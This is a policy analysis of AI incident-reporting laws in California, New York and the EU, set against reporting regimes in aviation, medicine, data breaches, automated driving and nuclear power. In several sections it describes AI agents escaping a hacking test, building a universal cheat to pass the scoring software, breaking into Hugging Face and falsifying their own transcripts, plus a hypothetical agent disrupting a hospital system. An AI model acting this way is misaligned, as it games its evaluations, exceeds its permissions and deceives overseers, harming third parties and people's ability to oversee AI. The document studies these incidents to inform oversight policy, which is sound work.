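The outcome of a report depends largely on which office receives it. Suppose that in February 2027 an agent escapes from a test at a large frontier developer and shuts down a hospital's scheduling system, and the delay in treatment injures a patient. The developer reports this to Cal OES, to the New York office that administers the RAISE Act and to the European Commission's AI Office. Officials would need to decide how urgent the report is, get the agent's logs, find the cause, warn others at risk, make sure the developer corrects the fault, and close the case. The three offices have very different powers to do these things.

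### Triage and requests for evidence

In California, developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review every report from a developer, but SB 53 sets no deadline and no method for deciding which reports to read first. New York's office must also review every developer report. The New York Legislature listed factors for officials to consider when they pass reports to other agencies, including the severity of the incident and any continuing risk. These factors would also work for setting the order of review.

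In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer and colleagues count the triage of incident information among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also advise the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to evaluate models. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. In the hospital case, a sensible triage would establish whether the agent is still running and whether other hospitals are exposed before looking into the cause, because those answers determine whom to call that day.

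Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies assess their own risks and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. But SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand evidence, so the developer can decline if officials ask for the agent's logs.

New York's office is in a somewhat better position. Large frontier developers must name three people to receive its inquiries, although the Act does not expressly require a reply. The office could perhaps add that requirement, because it can make any rules it needs to implement the Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's agency has no such broad power. The firm adds that New York's office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade.

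The EU has the strongest powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

### Who can order a correction

Neither Cal OES nor New York's office can order the developer to stop the test or repair the fault. Both can pass the report to somebody with more power, and New York's office must consider sending it to the state's Attorney General.

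Both states can also enforce corrections indirectly. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it responds to critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General can seek penalties if the developer breaks it. If the developer in the hospital case had promised to suspend any test after an escape but kept the test running, it could owe California up to $1 million. A developer that had promised only to "respond appropriately" would face much less risk of a penalty, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

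The Commission can go further under Article 93, which lets it "request" that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw the model from the market. Despite the wording, Article 101 allows fines for providers that do not comply. However, withdrawal achieves little when the model was never on the market, like the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation, which could take months, has raised serious concern.

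| Step | Cal OES | New York's office | EU AI Office and Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the report | Required | Required | Not expressly required |
| Demand more data | No express power | No express power, but can make rules | Permitted, with fines for refusal |
| Investigate the model | No express power | No express power | Permitted |
| Pass reports to other authorities | Permitted | Permitted | No express duty |
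| Order a correction | No | No | Permitted, with fines for refusal |
| Close the case | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure in the Act; the Code of Practice asks signatories for a final report |

Cal OES might stop receiving some reports. California and New York both let officials designate a federal reporting standard that developers can follow instead of the state's, if it is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each federal report. California would not, so a developer could report the hospital incident to the federal government without notifying Cal OES.

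### Staff and money

California's governor proposed two positions and $618,000 for Cal OES to run the reporting system in 2026–27, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same list of proposals includes three positions and $668,000 for the agency to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. Cal OES has 1,914 positions. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General leads, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for its work on SB 53. These figures are from March, before the legislature voted on the budget. Because of late amendments, legislators had no estimate of what SB 53 would cost Cal OES when they passed it.

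Two people can probably read all the reports that SB 53 now requires, because few events qualify, but a much broader trigger would produce too many for them. In the earlier example, a large company filed 6,700 reports on warning signs in a year. Two officials, each handling one report a day, would need about 15 years to get through them. Two people also could not easily investigate an incident like the Hugging Face breach while reading all the other reports.

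New York has avoided part of this problem by requiring large frontier developers to share the office's operating costs, so the office does not have to compete with other state programmes for funding.

The most likely federal source of technical help is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests models, but no statute designates it to receive incident reports. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

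The center also has no permanent head. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. It has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's connection to the White House has also grown closer, and that staff were recently asked to report informally to an office there. Critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring it more money and influence.

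Expertise matters because an agent's mistakes can be hard to see in its results. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. An official who has only the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires has the same problem.

### What the METR and Redwood inquiry could see

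The best-documented outside investigation so far is the one into the Hugging Face breach by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them to investigate, but they took no payment from the company, according to noze's article *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. The researchers also established what the agents were trying to achieve, whereas an ordinary security investigation might have stopped at the holes in the test environment. Knowing the agents' aims matters if, as researchers told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

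But the three researchers spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, and they could not have closely read most of the more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. If they had divided these equally, each would have had to read about 3,900 a day, or eight a minute for eight hours.

OpenAI's terms also limited the inquiry's scope. OpenAI had defined the incident as the last seven of the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the inquiry concentrated on those seven. It left out the warning signs in May and, according to noze, earlier episodes during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

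The researchers had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or, as Mission Local reports, the extent of its security failures, so a longer period would not have been enough. For example, on 27 June, a date the inquiry covered, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a suspicious hacking evaluation, but assessing that decision was outside the inquiry's scope. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said that the researchers "did a good job" but that their report did not address OpenAI's organisational failures.

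OpenAI could also redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not censor what they found, but we can learn little from it about what they might have found with wider access.

METR has since called on companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so that they can test explanations as well as suggest them. For example, if they suspected that impossible tasks had led the agents to attack Hugging Face, they could give the same model solvable tasks and see whether the attacks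 stopped.

### An independent investigation board

A company may invite investigators, but it can also refuse them. Members of Congress demanded key records about the breach from OpenAI and got little, according to Mission Local. One remedy is a permanent board with a legal right to investigate, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. After a significant incident, the board would look for the root cause and recommend changes to developers and policymakers. CSET took the idea from transport, where investigative boards already do this.

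Some people who found OpenAI's terms too restrictive support the proposal. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that carried *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted companies to give a neutral party the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. The commenter suggested that, if companies would not do this voluntarily, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity.

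A board would be expensive if it investigated everything. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Suppose each investigation took five people six months, at an annual cost of $250,000 per person. Investigating all 44 incidents would cost $27.5 million, almost three times CAISSI's annual budget. Investigating only the five worst would cost about $3.1 million. A board would therefore need to be able to decline cases, along with a rule that certain events, such as an intrusion into a hospital, always qualify.

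Companies have stronger grounds to object to giving investigators access. A board that copied training data and unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies, and running an agent that has already escaped once is risky. Investigators could work in the developer's own secure facilities, but they would then depend on the developer for equipment and technical help. They would need legal power to decide for themselves which records to examine and which experiments to run.

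The third objection is that employees who fear lawsuits might tell the board as little as possible. Legislators could bar courts from using the board's conclusions as evidence while leaving the underlying logs available to victims. That seems a fair compromise, though companies would still worry that plaintiffs could use a published finding to work out where to look for evidence.

These objections are not reason enough to reject the proposal for the few most serious incidents, because the present alternative is an inquiry in which the company under investigation sets the dates and the questions.

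### Warning the people at risk

After the hospital incident, other hospitals with the same scheduling software would need a warning within hours. Neither state law requires the developer or the state to warn them, or to tell the affected hospital that an AI agent caused the failure. Even an authority that receives a 24-hour notice of imminent danger has no duty under either law to pass it on.

Cal OES may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include victims or other developers. SB 53 does not appear to stop officials from writing their own warning, which they could send through a national network for sharing information about cyber threats. The center that runs the reporting portal enrols California's public bodies in this network for free. A public hospital could receive the warning this way, but officials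 would need another way to reach a private hospital or a company like Hugging Face.

### Confidential sharing between developers

Other developers need to know about the flaw that let the agent out. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share information confidentially about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A company may use what it receives only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or planning for incidents. The forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which can restrict what competitors tell one another.

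The forum says that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gives no examples that outsiders could check. The events of 2026 suggest that the arrangement has limits. OpenAI noticed its agents' unauthorised internet use in May, more than a year after the agreement took effect. Anthropic, another member, began searching its records for similar cases only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July, which seems to have prompted the search when the confidential channel had not. OpenAI may not have shared what it saw, or may not have understood it well enough to share.

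The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels like its own, because a broad legal duty would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members would have to comply with a broader duty, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But the concern about candour is reasonable, and legislators could address it by making the duty depend on the event itself, whether or not the company had discussed it with competitors. The forum is also right that a government can set up a way to receive reports and still lack the staff and procedures to act on them.

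### Annual summaries and the limits of anonymity

The public and companies outside the forum will have to rely mainly on official summaries. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. New York's first summary is due a year later and may include anything else its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

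An annual summary is too slow to serve as a warning. If Cal OES reviewed the hospital incident in February 2027, the Legislature might not read about it until January 2028. By then a developer could have released several new models with the same fault.

Anonymity is also hard when few companies report. Suppose two developers file reports in a year and the summary counts five incidents. A developer that filed two knows that its competitor filed three. If six developers report, each can work out only the total for the other five, but the details of an incident can still identify a company. Anyone who followed the news in 2026 would recognise OpenAI from a description of agents that left a hacking test and broke into a company that hosts AI models. New York's public list of large frontier developers will make guessing easier, because it will name most of the candidates.

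Cal OES could protect the company by leaving out the target, the type of test and the month. The entry might then read "one loss-of-control incident", which would not help another developer find the same flaw in its own systems. Hospitals can publish anonymous statistics about surgical errors because there are thousands of hospitals. With six companies, officials have to give up either most of the anonymity or most of the detail.

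Officials could do better by writing two documents, a public summary that gives totals and a confidential bulletin to every frontier developer. The bulletin would explain the technical fault and how to fix it, without naming the company. Competitors might still guess which company it was, but they could check their own test environments within days. SB 53 doesn't require such a bulletin or provide staff to write one.

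## What reporting has achieved in other industries

Pilots, hospitals, carmakers and nuclear plants were filing incident reports long before AI developers were. Their experience can help show what share of events officials hear about under a reporting requirement, and whether the requirement reduces harm. Researchers need an independent count of events to work out what share was reported. The effect on harm is harder to measure because governments usually introduce reporting alongside other safety rules.

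### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim looked at nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care in the United States. Mandatory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. Reporting of near misses is usually voluntary, and an industry often has several programmes for it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

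Companies exploit vague reporting thresholds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, once did not make clear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for a fault it had disputed. Precise rules can also leave gaps. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their data-breach laws, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

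*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, draws on other high-risk fields to recommend a similar division for AI. Reporting would initially be mandatory for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for lesser ones, because broad or ambiguous duties can discourage participation or fill the system with poor data.

The comparison of nine industries shows which designs are common, but it can't show that reporting makes an industry safer. Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting systems, and they did not do a full cost-benefit analysis.

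### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* (2001) uses these events to explain why the United States needed the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since the mid-1970s.

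Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. In return, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, it was inadvertent, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, and the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

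The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but it can't regulate anyone. American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. NASA collects people's reports of their own mistakes, but only the FAA punishes people or orders corrections, such as repairs that airlines must carry out.

The NASA system has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had, according to Wei and Heim. Nobody knows what share of near misses those reports cover. The railway regulator had less success with a similar programme, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective.

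Researchers have better figures on aircraft that hit birds and other animals. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by the wildlife expert Richard Dolbeer that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, even though the FAA's *No Fowl Play* describes reporting as voluntary. But according to Avionics Today (2015), Dolbeer's research that year found that 47% of strikes were reported in 2009–2013, up from 42% in the five years before. The 91% and 47% figures can't both be true of all strikes. The 91% may describe a subset, such as strikes that cause damage, so 47% looks like the safer figure for the whole.

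Dolbeer nevertheless concluded that reporting of wildlife strikes did not need to be mandatory, because the FAA was already receiving enough reports to track national trends (AIN, 2015). An incomplete sample can still show trends if the missing events are mostly harmless, and here they probably were. *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (FAA, 2025) shows that the average mass of reported birds fell from 0.76 kg in 2000 to 0.27 kg in 2024. As reporting improved, airports seem to have added mainly strikes involving small birds, which they had previously ignored.

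Whether reporting reduced harm is less clear. At the larger airports, which need an FAA certificate to serve airlines, the rates for commercial aircraft changed as follows:

| Per 100,000 aircraft movements | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported strikes | 12.70 | 41.29 |
| Reported strikes that caused damage | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| Share of reported strikes that caused damage | 11% | 3.5% |

The share of reported bird strikes that damaged aircraft, shown in the last row, fell because people reported more harmless strikes. The rate of damaging strikes hardly changed. If AI developers began to report many more minor incidents, a regulator could similarly mistake a fall in the share of serious incidents for a large improvement in safety.

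A flat rate of damage may still be an achievement, since the populations of 36 large bird species grew by a combined 62% between 1990 and 2018. Reports helped airports decide which animals to keep away. The Smithsonian Institution identifies species from the remains left by strikes, and the FAA has found that heavier birds are much more likely to damage an aircraft. Airports then discouraged Canada geese from feeding and nesting nearby. Geese moved down the list of the most frequently struck species while their population more than doubled.

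The pattern by altitude suggests that reporting alone did not produce this result. The rate of damaging strikes has risen above 1,500 feet but not below, where airports can manage the land and scare off birds. Pilots report strikes in both ranges, but an airport's wildlife plan has little effect on a bird at 5,000 feet. Airports with hazardous wildlife must have such plans, and since 2009 the FAA has allocated more than $400 million to plans, fences and related projects. The reports probably helped airports spend that money well.

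### Medicine

Doctors report only a small fraction of the harmful drug reactions they see. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports sent to authorities or manufacturers with a fuller count, for example from patients' records. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, but in the median hospital study about 95% of them still went unreported.

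Hospitals' internal reporting also misses most harm to patients. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, the inspector general of the US health department (2012) used doctors' reviews of Medicare patients' records to find harmful events, then checked which ones staff had reported internally. Staff had reported about 14% of the events. They had not considered another 62% reportable, often because they took the event for an ordinary complication. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. A clearer definition of a reportable event might have helped with the 62% more than a threat of punishment would.

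David Classen and colleagues found an even wider gap in a 2011 study of three hospitals, published in *Health Affairs*. All their methods together found 393 harmful events in 795 patient records, and voluntary reports had picked up four of them.

Despite these gaps, a few reports can be enough to reveal a dangerous product. In 1999 American officials received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants given a new rotavirus vaccine. In July they recommended suspending its use, then ran studies that confirmed the link. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Reporting worked because many doctors were independently watching the same product, the condition was rare and easy to recognise, and officials could compare vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones.

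Incident reports have led to less inside hospitals, where the inspector general found that they resulted in few changes to policy or practice. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) add that because health care relied on voluntary reporting, researchers were missing incidents and could not compare the data they had. Mandates do produce more reports about medical devices. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers with a legal duty to report supply 90% of the reports in the central database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

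### Data breaches

The best evidence that reporting reduces harm comes from data breaches, because American states passed notification laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. These laws require a company that loses people's personal information to tell those people. California's was the only one in force before 2005, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

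Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They could not simply count breaches, because a law makes companies disclose breaches they would once have hidden, so the number appears to rise. In simplified form, their model was:

identity theft = β × law + state effect + period effect + other factors

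The "law" term is 1 if a state has a notification law in that six-month period and 0 otherwise, so β measures the change associated with the law. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Arizona having more identity theft than Iowa. The period effect removes changes that affect every state at once. Other factors include income, unemployment and fraud. In a hypothetical example, if identity theft rose 4% in states that adopted a law and 10% in otherwise similar states that did not, the estimated effect of the law would be the six-point difference.

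Romanosky and colleagues found that breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Since breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts, this was a reduction of at most about 2% in all identity theft. The laws could have reduced theft by allowing people who knew about a breach to freeze their credit or close accounts, and by giving companies a reason to improve security so that they would not have to send notification letters.

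The result is sensitive to the data. A 2008 version of the study, which covered fewer years, found a reduction of just 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. That version concluded that the effect was not statistically significant, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* The data also include only thefts that victims chose to report. Romanosky and colleagues checked whether states had passed laws because identity theft was already high, and found no sign that states with more of it acted sooner.

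Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* compared laws of different designs using synthetic control, which matches each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. Where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, Wei and Heim report. In states that closed the encryption-key loophole, complaints fell by 13.1%. These effects are modest, but they suggest that who receives a report and what triggers it can matter more than whether a law exists.

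Breach notification laws let people protect themselves after a company loses their data, although organisations with weak security may not detect a breach at all (Kansas City Fed, 2016). The AI laws in California and New York don't require anyone to warn victims.

### Automated driving

The closest precedent for AI developers is a standing order that NHTSA issued in June 2021 to companies that make or operate automated vehicles or cars with advanced driver assistance. These companies had to report a crash if the system had been on within 30 seconds of it and the crash had a qualifying outcome, such as a death, a hospital visit, an inflated airbag or an injured pedestrian or cyclist. They had to file the first report within a day of learning of the crash and an update after ten days. Companies with fully automated vehicles also had to report minor crashes every month. Fines for not reporting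 could exceed $20,000 a day, up to a total of more than $100 million.

The first figures, released in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273. NHTSA warned against using the data to rank companies, because Tesla's cars automatically sent crash information to the company, while other firms often depended on customers' complaints. Tesla also had many more such cars on the road. Nobody could calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles each company's cars had driven with the system on. Likewise, a count of AI agents' escapes means little unless officials know how closely each developer monitored its agents and how many hours the agents ran.

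NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, set a minimum of $1,000 in property damage for reporting minor ones, and dropped driver-assistance crashes whose only notable consequence was a tow. This reduced paperwork, but officials would learn of dangerous faults later. NHTSA could revise the order without asking Congress because it was the agency's own rule, whereas only legislators can change the definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53.

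In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise filed its one-day and ten-day reports on time, but neither mentioned the dragging, the part of the accident that revealed most about the software.

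Cruise's staff said they had shown officials the full video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Lawyers hired by Cruise later blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than any plan to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

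Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle the criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. These sums were trivial for General Motors. Losing its California permits did far more damage, because Cruise could not carry passengers in driverless cars there without them, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Frontier AI developers do not need a permit, so regulators cannot penalize them by withdrawing one.

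Crash reports can lead to repairs. NHTSA has used them to open investigations, and Cruise recalled its whole fleet of 950 vehicles to correct the software. No study appears to have isolated the order's effect on the number of crashes. That effect is hard to isolate because the technology, the number of vehicles and where they drive have all changed since 2021.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants must report warning signs as well as harm, and the deadline depends on the event. A plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of starting a shutdown that its safety rules require, and within eight hours of finding that an important safety barrier has seriously degraded. A written analysis usually follows within 60 days. The commission keeps inspectors at each plant, so reports go to officials who already know the reactor,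 and it can order changes or suspend the licence.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes adapting the approach of nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biology to AI. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. For example, a developer that had claimed its model could not help an amateur find software flaws would have to report any case of an amateur using the model to find one, even if nobody exploited the flaw.

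This trigger would adapt as models changed, because the developer would write a new case for each one. But it would also give developers a reason to make vague claims that no event could contradict, so officials would have to review the case before relying on it. Ortega's proposal applies only from public release, so it would miss agents that escape during testing.

### Separating the effect of reporting

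Flying became much safer in the decades after the NASA system began, but reporting was one of many changes. Governments licensed pilots, inspected airlines and ordered repairs, while manufacturers built more reliable engines and systems that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft. Regulators and manufacturers may have learned from the reports which problems to work on. Nobody can say how many lives the reports saved, because there is no similar country that had all the other changes but no reporting system.

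| Industry | How complete reporting was | Evidence that it reduced harm | What else was at work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, wildlife strikes | 47% or 91%, depending on the estimate | Suggestive: damage stayed flat where airports had plans | Compulsory plans, over $400 million in funding | Avionics Today; Wei and Heim; FAA |
| Medicine | About 6% of drug reactions; 14% of harm in US hospitals | Clear in some drug and vaccine cases, weak inside hospitals | Follow-up studies, power to stop sales | Hazell and Shakir; US health inspector general |
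| Data breaches | Unknown | 6.1% less identity theft from breaches | Consumers' precautions, spending on security | Romanosky and colleagues |
| Automated driving | Uneven between companies | Individual recalls, no measured overall effect | Permits, recall powers | NHTSA |

Only the data breach studies here have a credible comparison group, and they find a small effect. Many of the laws they examine only required companies to send letters to customers, which is an unusually weak form of reporting. A regime that also investigated breaches and ordered corrections might have achieved more, but its results would be partly due to those powers.

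### What carries over to AI

Parallel channels look worth copying. Besides catching events that developers miss, they let officials estimate how many incidents nobody reports, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, outsiders report 20, and ten appear on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents that outsiders knew about. If they reported half of all the others too, the total would be:

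30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists contain 40 different incidents, so about another 20 would be missing from both. This estimate would probably be too low, because developers have more reason to report an incident that an outsider might expose. An escape that leaves no trace outside the company is likely to be missing from both lists. Even with only a rough minimum, California would know more than it does now.

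Precise triggers, short first reports and the power to amend thresholds also transfer fairly easily to AI. So does the separation of roles among NASA, the safety board and the FAA, although it requires three institutions and most AI regimes have only one small office.

Conditional immunity is harder to transfer to AI. Pilots can protect their licences by reporting to NASA, but AI engineers don't need a licence. They are more likely to fear punishment by their employer, from which the government can't grant immunity, and the companies fear lawsuits and competitors. Wei and Heim note that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, while the AI industry has almost no unions. They also warn that a relationship as close as the one between the FAA and airlines could let the AI industry capture its regulator.

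Drug reaction reporting can work even when 94% of reactions go unreported, because thousands of doctors watch the same drug and some will report what they see. If one of the six frontier developers doesn't report, officials may lose everything they would have learned about its unreleased models. But with only six developers, inspectors could realistically visit them all and compare their logs with their reports, which nobody could do for every doctor in the country.

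Lessons from incidents stay useful for less time when the technology changes quickly. An airliner design may fly for decades, so fixing a fault found in its first year can prevent accidents for a long time. An AI developer may replace a model within months. Reports about test environments, passwords and internet access should stay useful for longer than reports about one model's quirks, because the next model will often run on the same systems.

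Investigators also understand machines like aircraft far better than AI models. They can examine a broken part, explain why it failed and order airlines to replace it. Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic, and that fixing them in the model itself is harder than patching a security flaw. If a developer retrained a model after an escape and saw no more escapes in 1,000 tests, it still might not know whether it had removed the cause or made the behaviour rarer.

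Deliberate evasion by the system itself has no real precedent in these industries. Cruise's staff, rather than its car, left facts out of a report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts. Voluntary reporting of bird strikes was good enough because the unreported strikes mostly involved small birds, and falsification by agents undermines that reasoning for AI. If more capable agents are better at hiding what they do, the unreported incidents could be the most serious ones, and a regulator could receive fewer reports as the danger grew.

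## Is reporting a sufficient first step?

People who call reporting a good first step may mean that it is worth having, that governments should adopt it before stronger rules, or that it is enough for now. Regulators can learn from incident reports even when many incidents go unreported, but relying on those reports gets riskier as AI agents become better at hiding what they do.

Reporting requirements are worth having if they do more good than having no law. Supporters who say reporting should come first must also show that a stronger law would work badly today or could not pass. The claim that reporting is enough for now is much harder to support, because it requires showing that a catastrophe is unlikely before stronger rules arrive, or that no rule available today would make one less likely.

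Most evidence from other industries suggests that reporting is useful. In 1999, 15 reports were enough to draw attention to a dangerous vaccine. But officials who read reports about medicines, aircraft and reactors can also stop sales, order repairs or suspend a licence, so their success is little evidence of how well reporting would work in a country without such powers.

### The case for starting with reports

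A reporting duty costs little compared with most regulation. California's governor asked for two staff positions to run the state's system, and a developer files an incident report only when something goes wrong. Monitoring agents well enough to notice incidents costs more, but developers need to do that anyway to protect their own systems.

The main argument for starting with reports is that governments don't yet know enough to write good rules. If they act early on limited evidence, they may adopt measures that prove useless, but if they wait, they may be unprepared for a sudden advance in AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, when it considered SB 53 in July 2025. In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma" and argue that SB 53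 eases it by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later.

For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. If several developers reported escapes through such servers, a legislature could require developers to isolate those servers. Without the reports, it might require only "reasonable" containment, and developers would have to guess what that meant. Hoefer adds that reports would give testers real behaviour to look for and help insurers judge which controls reduce risk.

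California's expert working group first set out the "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group drew on historical cases, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. A government that accepts all of these as evidence can act before people get hurt.

Carnegie's support for the approach is not independent. Scott Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on both reports, according to Carnegie's list of the earlier report's authors. Some contributors to the later report have also changed jobs. Cuéllar, Carnegie's president until 2026, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at Cal OES. The moves to Anthropic and OpenAI are relevant because AI companies would probably prefer a disclosure law to a licensing system. But the report also calls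 for stronger outside verification, which companies have less reason to want.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and write that it should not be the last. For example, they want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. So they defend starting with reporting, but don't claim that it is enough.

Reading reports should also teach officials what questions to ask, which would prepare them to enforce a stronger law. But two officials at Cal OES won't learn much from the current law, because no publicly known incident has qualified for reporting under it.

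Later laws can also build on a reporting law. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's approach as based on the belief that disclosure can create the "information infrastructure" for future AI policy. A legislature that wanted to add audits would already have a definition of the companies to audit, safety frameworks for auditors to check, and an office to receive their findings.

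### Why critics call it too weak

Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The law mostly requires a report after somebody has been injured, which is too late to prevent the injury. A broader trigger would bring earlier warnings, but the state would still need to check what companies told it. SB 53 provides no systematic way to do that, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If nobody checks, the public may take an absence of reports as a sign of safety.

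A weak law can also take the place of a stronger one. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about lawmakers' criticism of the SB 1047 veto, a spokesperson replied that the governor had since signed SB 53. A governor who has signed a reporting law can say he has dealt with the problem, and legislators may not want to reopen a bargain that took two years to reach. But Newsom had already rejected the stronger bill, so the alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law.

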